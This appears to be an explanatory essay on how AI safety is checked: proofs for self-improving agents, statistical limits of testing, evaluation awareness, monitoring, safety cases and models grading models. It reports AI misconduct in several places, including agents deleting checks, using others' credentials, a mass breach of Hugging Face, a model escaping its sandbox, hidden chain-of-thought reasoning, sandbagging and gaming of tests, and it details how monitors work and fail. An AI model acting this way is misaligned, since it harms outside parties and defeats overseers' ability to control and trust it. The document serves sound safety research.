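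Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, let agents rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements, which the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps fixed. The fixed procedure suits programming, because a better programmer is also better at rewriting its own code, but the same is not true of a better reviewer of scientific papers. In predicting whether conferences had accepted papers, the new system's median accuracy rose from 0 to 0.71. The original Darwin Gödel Machine stayed at 0. A version adapted by hand reached 0.59, but the difference between it and the new system was not statistically significant. The starting score of 0 exaggerates the gain, since the first agent failed only because it gave its answers in the wrong format.

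The scores that guide these three systems measure performance at tasks. A change that removed a safeguard without lowering the score could therefore survive.

In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) do test whether safety survives, using controlled experiments rather than another general self-improving system. Their starting program checks for permission before every protected action. Language models then edit the program to make it more efficient, for example by storing the answer and checking again only when the user's access token changes version. The edited program passes all the original tests. The researchers then change the rules so that permission also depends on a grant held elsewhere, which someone can withdraw without changing the token. The edited program keeps performing protected actions after the grant is withdrawn.

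After such changes in the rules, 22 of 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised were unsafe, while the starting programs remained correct. A further experiment used the Darwin Gödel Machine's own code for picking parents and updating the archive. In 22 of 48 runs, the system kept selecting an unsafe program through the hundredth round, even though the archive contained a correct one, because it ranked programs by their old scores. Ranking them by the current tests led to a correct choice in all 48 runs. But when the researchers combined events in ways those tests had not covered, 6 of the 48 chosen programs still acted without permission.

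Systems sometimes kept using a program after tests had found a fault in it. One common-sense rule keeps the current program if every proposed replacement fails the tests, but the current program may fail them too. This happened in 14 of the matched comparisons, and the unsafe program stayed in use each time. Returning to the starting program restored safety in all 14. With full testing from the start, or with a rule that returned to an earlier program only if it passed the current tests, the final programs were fully correct and still cut running costs by more than 43 per cent on average, not counting the cost of testing.

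Zhang, Wang and colleagues call a recorded pass a "certificate", and their results show that it can go out of date. A proof can also go out of date. One for the more efficient program would have assumed that permission changes only when the token's version does. But that assumption would have appeared in the proof, so anyone changing the rules could have seen what to recheck.

### Proving safety and testing usefulness

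Zhang, Hu and colleagues think it is impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI are beneficial, so a machine that required such proofs would hardly change. Their system added about half of the new agents in its SWE-bench run to its archive, and the best of them solved half the tasks. But the developers know only how each agent scored on the tasks it attempted, and those scores don't guarantee how it will behave elsewhere.

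Much of this trade-off arises because Schmidhuber chose to prove that a program is useful, which is one of the hardest properties to prove because it depends on everything the program will encounter. A proof-checking gate like Amin's could enforce narrower properties, such as leaving a permission check in place, and benchmarks could then be used to choose which accepted changes to keep. A misleading benchmark might lead to a worse program being chosen, but that program would still have the proved property.

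Zhang, Hu and colleagues mention a similar idea, an unmodifiable part of the system that could evaluate the rest and halt it. For broader kinds of safety, which nobody has specified precisely, developers of self-improving programs still have to rely on tests.

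## Frontier models judged by tests and monitoring

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, rely on tests too. Before releasing a model, they run it on thousands of tasks and count how often it deceives the user, exceeds its permissions or helps with something dangerous. After the release, they monitor what it does. Nobody can currently prove that a model of this size is aligned.

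Society accepts this kind of evidence even when lives are at stake. Nobody has proved the control software in airliners entirely correct. Regulators approve it after examining tests, reviews and the way the engineers worked, and fewer than one scheduled jet flight in a million has a fatal accident. Doctors relied on what happened to their patients when they prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it works.

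Tests also avoid some of the difficulties of proof. They run the actual model, including any features its developers have not noticed, and they do not require anyone to define every bad result beforehand. This is a large advantage when the target is as vague as alignment. People already accept evidence short of proof for nearly every useful machine.

Still, testing is weaker evidence of safety for AI than for aircraft or medicines. Engineers load a wing to one and a half times the greatest load they expect in service, and if it holds, they can infer that it will hold under lighter loads. They can't make the same inference about software, since a program can work on the inputs 999 and 1,001 and fail on 1,000. A language model may also notice that it is being tested and behave differently, whereas a tablet contains the same chemicals inside and outside a trial.

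### How much a clean record shows

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of its uses. If n trials are independent and representative of real use, the chance that the model passes all of them is (1 − p)^n. If the model passes them all, the 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance is 5 per cent, because any higher failure rate would make that result even less likely. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

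Medical statisticians call this the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand popularised it in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). If 3,000 people take a new medicine and none of them suffers liver failure, the medicine may still cause liver failure in one patient in 1,000. For a model with a billion uses a day, the rule gives these figures:

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible | Failures a day at a billion uses |
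|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The true number of failures may be zero, since the bound is only the highest number the trials have not ruled out. How much that matters depends on the failure. People can tolerate 300,000 clumsy summaries a day, but a developer may want to show that the model will cause a certain kind of disaster less than once in ten years. At a billion uses a day, this would take about 11 trillion trials without a failure, which is equal to about thirty years of use.

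Engineers faced this problem long before language models. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, covers systems such as flight controls, for which a common target is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that a program meets this target takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 340,000 years on one computer, or 34 years on 10,000 at once.

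Butler and Finelli argued that having separate teams write several versions of the program and letting the versions vote doesn't avoid this problem, because nobody can assume that the versions fail independently. If two versions each failed on one input in 10,000, and did so independently, they would fail together on one in 100 million. But in an earlier experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 separately written versions of one program and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Without independence, testers would have to establish that two versions rarely fail together, which takes as much testing as the method was supposed to save.

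Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They found that someone who starts with almost no opinion about a program's failure rate, and then watches it run without failure, should give it about an even chance of running for as long again without failing. After 10,000 failure-free trials, the chance that the next 10,000 are also failure-free is about one half, and the chance that the next billion are is about one in 100,000.

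People who start with a good opinion of the program may end with more confidence in it. But to believe in a failure rate of one in a billion after any feasible test, they must have believed something close to it beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini looked for other grounds for such a belief, including the record of similar products and good engineering practice. They found that combining these helps, but not enough to reach the levels that the most critical systems need.

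A long record of safe use is harder to build for frontier models than for flight software, because developers replace the models so quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra the following month. Even thirty years of clean use of earlier models would be little evidence that a new one is safe.

### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

Counting failures wastes information, because a model that gives a safe answer may have come close to giving a dangerous one. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so evaluators can calculate how likely it is to produce a particular harmful text, even if it would do so only once in a quadrillion attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures this probability for each of a set of queries, then examines how the highest probability grows as more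 queries are added.

Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability of a harmful output from any single query rises in a regular pattern as the number of queries grows, which let them extrapolate. Suppose, as an invented example, that this probability is 10^−16 among 1,000 queries and 10^−8 among 10,000, so the exponent halves when the number of queries rises tenfold. If the pattern continues, the highest probability will be 10^−4 among 100,000 queries, 10^−2 among a million and 10^−1 among 10 million. A developer who has tested 10,000 queries and seen no failure can then predict that 10 million queries will probably include one with about a 1 in 10 chance of producing the harmful output. The researchers made successful forecasts for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, for behaviours that included helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power.

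*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates how often small models produce a given word when the rate is too low for ordinary sampling to detect. The best methods search for inputs that make the word likely, then adjust the estimate to account for the search. Another method fits a distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolates from it, much like the best-guess arguments that Christiano and colleagues want to formalise. It did worse than searching but better than ordinary sampling.

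These methods go beyond 3/n by replacing trials with assumptions. Jones and colleagues assume that future queries will come from the same distribution as the test queries and that the pattern will continue beyond the sampled range. A new kind of user, or a new tool connected to the model, breaks the first assumption. Wu and Hilton's method requires an exact description of the input distribution, which nobody has for inputs from the public.

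Testers can also search for failures, as OpenAI does by using AI agents to provoke misbehaviour in the model under test. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も*, a Japanese summary of the company's methods, these agents have found models using someone else's credentials to finish a task, deleting a check that was in their way and inventing substitute data without telling the user. Such a search can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary use. If the search finds nothing, the searcher may not have been good enough.

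### Models that recognise a test

These calculations all depend on the trials being representative. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, undermines this condition. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its test results are not a reliable guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and conversation records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one item from each source, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test item as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and about 92 per cent for people. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model remarked on being tested in about 13 per cent of the conversations in an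 automated audit. Such figures probably understate how often models suspect a test, since a model can do so without remarking on it.

Models now recognize tests more often. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), Rodriguez says safety testers found that Astra could tell around half the time that it was being tested. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの安全性測定方法を解説* describes a chart from OpenAI in which newer and stronger models show more test awareness on every measure. One reason is that more capable models are better at spotting flaws in artificial environments, such as made-up data that do not quite fit together.

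The harm from a model recognising tests depends on which ones it recognises. If it recognises half of them at random, and always behaves well when it does, 10,000 clean trials provide only as much evidence as 5,000 unrecognised ones. The upper bound on its failure rate then doubles to 6 in 10,000. The harm is much greater if the model recognises the tests that matter most. For example, 1,000 of the 10,000 tests might give it an opportunity for serious misconduct, but be so contrived that it recognises all but ten. Even if the model behaves well in those ten, the developer cannot exclude a failure rate of about 26 per cent in such situations.

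*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) provides direct evidence that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions such as hiding information from its user. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

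OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often engage in "metagaming", or reasoning about what a test is for and how to satisfy it. These models heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what most people would expect. OpenAI suggests that the reason is what a model thinks the test is measuring. For instance, a model that takes a locked door to be part of a puzzle may think it is supposed to get through. Awareness of being tested can therefore make a model look either better or worse than it is, so a developer cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. The study also found that models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests kept some value for comparing models.

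Developers have several ways to reduce the problem:

- They can make the tests more realistic. OpenAI replays real conversations, with identifying details removed, to compare how different models continue them. This helps until the next model notices what is still artificial.
- They can compare test results with what happens in real use, as in the study of metagaming. This measures the gap, but only after people have started using the model, and only for failures common enough to count.
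- They can look for the activity inside the network that goes with suspecting a test, and suppress it. When Anthropic did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5, some kinds of misbehaviour became more frequent. But the intervention may alter other things in the model, and nobody knows whether it removes all of the suspicion.
- They can refuse to go on when awareness is too high. OpenAI now recommends tracking it during training, with thresholds that block further progress, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports.

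*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites a 2026 experiment in which models refused more harmful requests on safety benchmarks after training on texts that describe how evaluations work. Such texts are easy to find on the internet, so a developer who wants reliable tests has to control the training data as well as how realistic the tests are. A stronger formal system would not help, because the evidence would still come from unrepresentative conditions.

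### GPT-6.1 Astra and the attack on Hugging Face

Testing had a clear success in September 2026, when OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported the decision in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes the newspaper's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had taken, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when this might be unsafe.

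Tests are well suited to findings like this. Detecting that a rate of deception has risen from 2 to 4 per cent takes about 1,100 trials of each model, with a one-in-five chance of missing the change. Showing that a rate is below one in a million takes three million. Tests can therefore give a developer good reason to hold a model back long before they could give good reason to trust it completely. GPT-6.1 Astra's poor results also suggest that evaluation awareness had not made the tests useless. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, as it should be if the tests work.

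Two months earlier, a test had itself caused harm. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) notes that they reached the production systems Hugging Face's customers rely on. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

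METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published the findings of its investigation in August. About 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked. Some realised they were not supposed to do this. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* quotes one agent's reasoning: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

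The incident undermines two further assumptions behind the statistics. The first is that trials are independent, which the 3/n bound requires. When agents influence each other, running 1,200 of them may be closer to one trial than to 1,200, and a clean result would then have been weak evidence of safety. The second is that a failure during testing does no harm. This is nearly true for software tested in isolation, but a model that can break into other companies' systems can do damage during a test just as it can in use. The test therefore needs safeguards before anyone knows how the model behaves.

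The evaluation was justified, because without it the same tendencies might have appeared later, when customers were using the model. OpenAI responded seriously to the July attack, pausing some of its training for two weeks and tightening the isolation of its test environments, but this left gaps it did not know about. On 20 September, a model in training got past the network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

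### Watching models in use

Monitoring means inspecting a model's actions, outputs or written reasoning during use. It avoids unrepresentative trials because it samples real use, and it supplies far more trials than testing does. Suppose a model fails once in a million uses. A test with 10,000 trials has a 1 per cent chance of showing a failure. At a billion uses a day, the model would fail about 1,000 times on the first day, and a monitor that detects nine in ten failures would find about 900.

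The monitor's own errors then become a problem. If it raises a false alarm on one harmless use in 1,000, it produces about a million false alarms that day, so fewer than one alarm in 1,000 is real. No team of people could investigate them all. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how OpenAI handles this in training and evaluation. Small classifiers examine the activity inside the network at every word or word fragment the model produces. They pass anything suspicious to other AI systems, which review the whole sequence of events and alert people if the concern still seems justified. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it monitors.

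Monitoring has already found failures that tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on one problem for a long time. When some of OpenAI's staff began using it, it misbehaved in ways that the tests before deployment had all missed, and the company withdrew it. One cause was that the model tended to forget instructions during long tasks. OpenAI trained it to remember them better, made new tests from the real incidents, and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it until the user has checked what is happening. OpenAI says models that did better on the new tests also behaved more safely in real use.

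To check the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small number of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is encouraging, but replaying known incidents can show only that the monitor recognises similar ones. Monitoring also depends to some extent on the model not interfering with it. In one internal case, an agent misread an ordinary instruction from its user and switched off a security alert.

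Whether monitoring can replace a guarantee depends on what happens after the first failure. If a model gives a thousand customers the wrong refund, the company can pay them back and correct the model at a known cost. For recurring harm that can be repaired, monitoring is in some ways better than proof, because it catches failures that nobody thought to include in a specification.

The reasoning fails for harm that is complete before anyone can react. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. For likely breaches of critical security boundaries, its staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so an hour may pass before they act. OpenAI can stop further output from its research systems within 35 seconds of an order, but nobody can take back data that an agent has already copied to an outside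 computer, or instructions for making a pathogen that a user has already read. Blocking each action until a monitor approves it could stop such harm before it happens, but it would slow the model down, and the monitor would still have to recognise the harmful action. As with proofs about a model's behaviour, no monitor can do this correctly for every possible program, though it may do it well for the actions a particular system can take.

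*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* adds that an agent able to copy itself may turn a single failure into thousands. If one failure leads to more, counting failures per use understates the danger, and stopping the first one matters more than estimating how often failures occur.

### Written reasoning that is harder to read

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text has been among the best sources of evidence about what a model is trying to do. If a model writes that it intends to cheat, a monitor can detect this before the model acts. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability" for how reliably monitors can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

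OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, reports that monitorability has fallen. Astra has more control than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI's researchers instructed it to escape the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card, which calls the decrease "substantial". Rodriguez adds that Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading.

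The same overview says that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, monitors flagged Astra about half as often as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. But fewer flags could mean either that Astra misbehaved less or that the monitors caught a smaller share of its misbehaviour. Suppose Sol misbehaves 100 times and the monitors flag 80 of those cases. If they flag 40 cases for Astra, it may have misbehaved 50 times with the same chance of detection, or 100 times with half the chance.

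OpenAI has reasons to prefer the favourable reading. It found the weakness in monitoring mostly when it had told the model to escape detection, and Astra also did better on separate tests of whether it respects security boundaries. A model's actions, such as deleting a file, leave traces even if its reasoning does not mention them. OpenAI also saw no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, which suggests that a model would have to reason visibly to do anything that takes a lot of thought. These points are sensible, but they rest partly on tests, which the model can often recognise, so tests and monitoring, the two main sources of evidence, have weakened at the same time.

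If developers penalise a model whenever its written reasoning (its chain of thought) reveals a plan to cheat, they may unintentionally teach it to leave the plan out and cheat anyway. Experiments in 2025 found that training against a monitor can have this effect. OpenAI therefore recommends that the automated graders used in training not see the chain of thought.

Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers several times before it produces the next word, so more of the work can take place inside the network. Several safety researchers feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until models reasoned entirely in a form that people cannot read. They did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting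 group, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

### Assembling a safety case

Tests, monitoring and containment each leave gaps, and developers have begun to combine them in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Companies in industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long written them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers should also be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

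The attraction is that several modest claims can support a strong one. Suppose a developer wants to show that a training run is unlikely to cause an attack on another company, and argues as follows:

1. There is at most a 1 in 10 chance that the model attempts such an attack during the run. The evidence is its behaviour in tests and in earlier runs.
2. If it does, there is at most a 1 in 100 chance that it gets out of the sandbox. The evidence is that 300 independent attempts by similar models all failed, which by the rule of three is just enough.
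3. If it gets out, there is at most a 1 in 10 chance that the monitors fail to stop it in time. The evidence is a series of rehearsals.

Multiplying these probabilities gives at most 1 in 10,000. Showing this directly would take 30,000 clean training runs, which no company could carry out. The separate claims need only a few hundred trials.

Multiplying the figures is valid only if each one is estimated assuming the earlier steps have happened. Butler and Finelli rejected the voting programs on this point. A model that can get out of the sandbox is more capable than most and may therefore be harder to monitor. If the monitors miss half of the attacks by such models, the risk rises to 1 in 2,000. The developer can learn the right figure only by rehearsing with models that can escape, and there may be few of these.

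A safety case can include proofs. If a developer could prove that a sandbox blocks all outgoing traffic, given stated assumptions about the hardware, the proof could replace the 300 attempts, and the developer could test the assumptions instead. The AI itself could write the proof if a simple program checked it. The claim about how often the model attempts an attack would still depend on tests, since nobody has proved such a claim for a large network.

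OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges with each gain in capability.

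The technical part of the proposal covers alignment, containment and monitoring. Developers should find and repair training tasks that reward cheating, and should have their own models attack the sandboxes to find weaknesses. They should also store records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter. If an important alert gets no response by a set deadline, the training run should stop automatically. This last rule is a good one because it stops the run even when the people responsible are asleep or busy.

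卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes OpenAI's rules for the people involved. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent that the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. OpenAI is also supposed to have a plan ready for pausing all affected runs if someone later discovers a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw. After a serious incident, the company would investigate the cause and publish the results.

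The dissent deals with a weakness that other industries know well, which is that people who write an argument to reach a particular conclusion usually reach it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for decades. An AI developer with a competitor to beat has at least as much reason to want a favourable conclusion as they did.

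Thezvi, a blogger who follows AI policy, thinks that carrying out the proposal in full would greatly improve on current practice but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even when the safeguards stop it. That seems right, because attempts are the evidence for the first claim in the example above, and a developer who recorded only successful ones would have almost no data on it.

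MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* makes a more general objection, which also applies to safety cases. Developers imagine ways things could go wrong and list warning signs for each, but the list is never complete, and an AI that differs greatly from people may do something nobody could have expected. MIRI wants developers to estimate the total risk and stop if it exceeds the benefits. Anyone estimating the total would probably still need some list of what might happen. But the objection shows that the 1 in 10,000 in the example covers only one kind of disaster by one route, so the developer should not present it as the risk of the training run.

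The September guidelines cover only training with reinforcement learning, as the Indian Express points out, and not the use of models by staff and customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. During training, when developers know least about the model, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, and it no longer gives models live access to the internet. After release, when the model can affect the most people, customers want it to act on the open internet, so the safety case has to depend more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding software.

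OpenAI's leaders have since proposed that every company be required to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models pass agreed levels of capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they want the criteria for passing the first level to focus on monitorability. Under such a rule, a model that behaved perfectly in every test might still be held back because its developers could not follow what it was doing. OpenAI suggests defining the levels by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other evaluations. It has published its own models' perplexity over time, but the figures come from its internal code and outsiders cannot verify them.

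## Who checks the model: its own developer's AI or an outside auditor

Testing a frontier model produces far more text than a developer's staff can read, so the developer's other models now do much of the reading. In practice, self-verification means that another model, built by the same company in much the same way, runs the tests and grades the answers. The tested model does not have to prove a theorem about itself.

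### Claude models that test Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published with the model in July, describes how the company used its own models to test Opus 5. Anthropic started from about 1,600 scenarios, most of them written by hand. An investigator model acted out each scenario with Opus 5 twice, playing the user, inventing tool results, and rewinding the conversation to try something else. A judge model then scored the roughly 3,200 sessions on several dozen kinds of behaviour. The investigators were Mythos and a version of Opus 4.8 without the usual safeguards, and the judge was Mythos 5.

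Opus 4.8 also summarised about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of Opus 5's training. Various Claude models read about 400 of the transcripts in full, and a person examined the claims that seemed noteworthy. Elsewhere in the assessment, experts read hundreds of transcripts themselves, and the UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests.

Anthropic then gave Mythos 5 access to many of its internal Slack channels and asked whether a near-final draft of the alignment assessment matched what staff had been saying. Mythos 5 called the draft honest but named two shortfalls. The draft did not discuss how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other AI agents, including that it sometimes passed their claims on to users without checking them. The draft also understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later took them back. Anthropic revised the draft and published the review.

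Mythos 5's criticisms of the draft were specific, and Anthropic would not have published them if it wanted only praise. But Mythos 5 was comparing the draft with what Anthropic's staff already believed, so its review could not reveal a problem the staff had missed. Mythos 5 had also judged the audit sessions, and if it had graded them too leniently, it was unlikely to notice when it reviewed the results.

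*When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique of the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reports an earlier and more direct case in which Anthropic, under time pressure, used the model to debug the software that was testing it. Anthropic itself warned that a misaligned model could use such work to influence how its own abilities are measured. Agent 114, the self-improving program, did something similar when it removed the markers its test relied on, though it showed no sign of a wider plan.

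In its report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, Anthropic judged that the model was not good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence about it. Some of that evidence came from another Claude model. According to the system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded 1,000 transcripts for signs of sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. An older model is less likely to be able to deceive its developers, but it is also more likely to miss deception by a newer one.

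Claude models also produce figures that outsiders use to judge how fast AI is advancing. In September 2026 Anthropic reported in its R&D Automation Index that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings. If those models overestimated Claude's contribution, the company would look more advanced and more dangerous than it is.

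### Asking the model directly

A developer could also ask the model about itself, and several experiments have measured how reliable such answers are. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic recorded the activity inside a Claude model that goes with a particular concept, such as text in capital letters. He then added that activity while the model was doing something else and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two models that did best on this test, detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. It hardly ever reported an unusual thought when he had added nothing.

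With those rates, a "yes" is strong evidence and a "no" is weak evidence. Someone who thinks a concept is 50 per cent likely to be present should still think it about 44 per cent likely after the model denies it.

Models can sometimes describe their own habits without being told about them. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always the riskier gamble. The training never mentioned risk-taking as a trait, but the model afterwards described itself as bold. The researchers also trained models with a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. These models could sometimes tell that they had a backdoor, but by default they could not state the trigger, which is what a developer most needs to know.

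A model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and other researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the answer while another computes the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the standard method of carrying the one.

Opus 5 sometimes misdescribed reasoning it had written out. In one training episode, it was given a cube-folding puzzle, wrote privately that the answer to such puzzles was commonly B, and chose B. It then told the user that it had checked how the diagonals on the faces would meet. Anthropic adds that Opus 5 often says it cannot introspect reliably.

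The experiments on concepts, gambling and addition concern things that a model has no obvious reason to hide. A model with a goal that its developers would remove has a reason to hide that goal, so its denials are even less reliable than the 20 per cent detection rate suggests.

### Auditors tested on planted faults

To measure how good an auditor is, researchers need models whose faults they already know. *AuditBench* (2026) supplies 56 of them, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty, that the model does not disclose when asked. An investigator agent talks to a model over many turns, uses the tools researchers give it, and then guesses the hidden behaviour.

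The agent did best with tools that helped it question the model, rather than tools that looked inside the network. The researchers also found what they call a tool-to-agent gap, where a tool could turn up an accurate clue that the agent then failed to use. Developers who test an interpretability tool by itself may therefore overestimate what it adds to an automated audit.

In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic had tested a similar agent on a model that it had secretly trained to exploit flaws in the scoring systems used in training. A single run of the agent found the underlying fault about 13 per cent of the time, and the rate rose to 42 per cent when another agent pooled the findings of many runs. This is impressive for work that had taken teams of researchers days, but the agent still missed a known fault more often than it found it. If such an agent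 finds no fault in a model, that is weak evidence that the model has none.

Planted faults are also limited to those somebody thought of. An agent's success on them is the best available measure of its skill, but it may not carry over to accidental faults that nobody has a name for.

### Lenient graders and shared mistakes

A model may grade its own work too leniently. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which GPT-4 could recognise its own writing and this ability correlated with a preference for it. One explanation is that models give higher marks to text they find predictable, and a model's own text is predictable to it. Later work found that models also prefer the output of similar models.

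In the paper's experiments, models judged the same action in different contexts that varied only in whether they implied that the model had taken the action itself. The models were more lenient when the action seemed to be their own. The difference was largest for incorrect code and harmful actions on a computer, which monitors are meant to catch.

Some newer models do well on a simpler test. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic told its models that Claude had written certain transcripts and measured how much this raised their ratings of them. The rise was less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, while the older Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism. But a grader that tries to be fair can easily discount an explicit label, and it might still be lenient when the context only implies that the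 work is its own.

Removing favouritism would not remove shared blind spots. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that the evaluators in that card come largely from the same family as the model, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Suppose there are 1,000 faults and each of two graders misses 10 per cent of them. The share that both miss is the share the first misses, multiplied by the share of those that the second misses too:

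| How the second grader does on the 100 faults the first missed | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|
| Misses 10 of them, as it would if the errors were independent | 10 (1%) |
| Misses 60 of them | 60 (6%) |
| Misses all of them, because the errors coincide | 100 (10%) |

In the last case the second grader adds nothing. Each grader looks equally good when tested separately, so a developer can tell these cases apart only by examining the faults the first one missed.

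Checking a model with another company's model helps less than one might hope, because both can make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Butler and Finelli saw the same problem in aircraft software that relies on several programs voting, since the programs can fail together.

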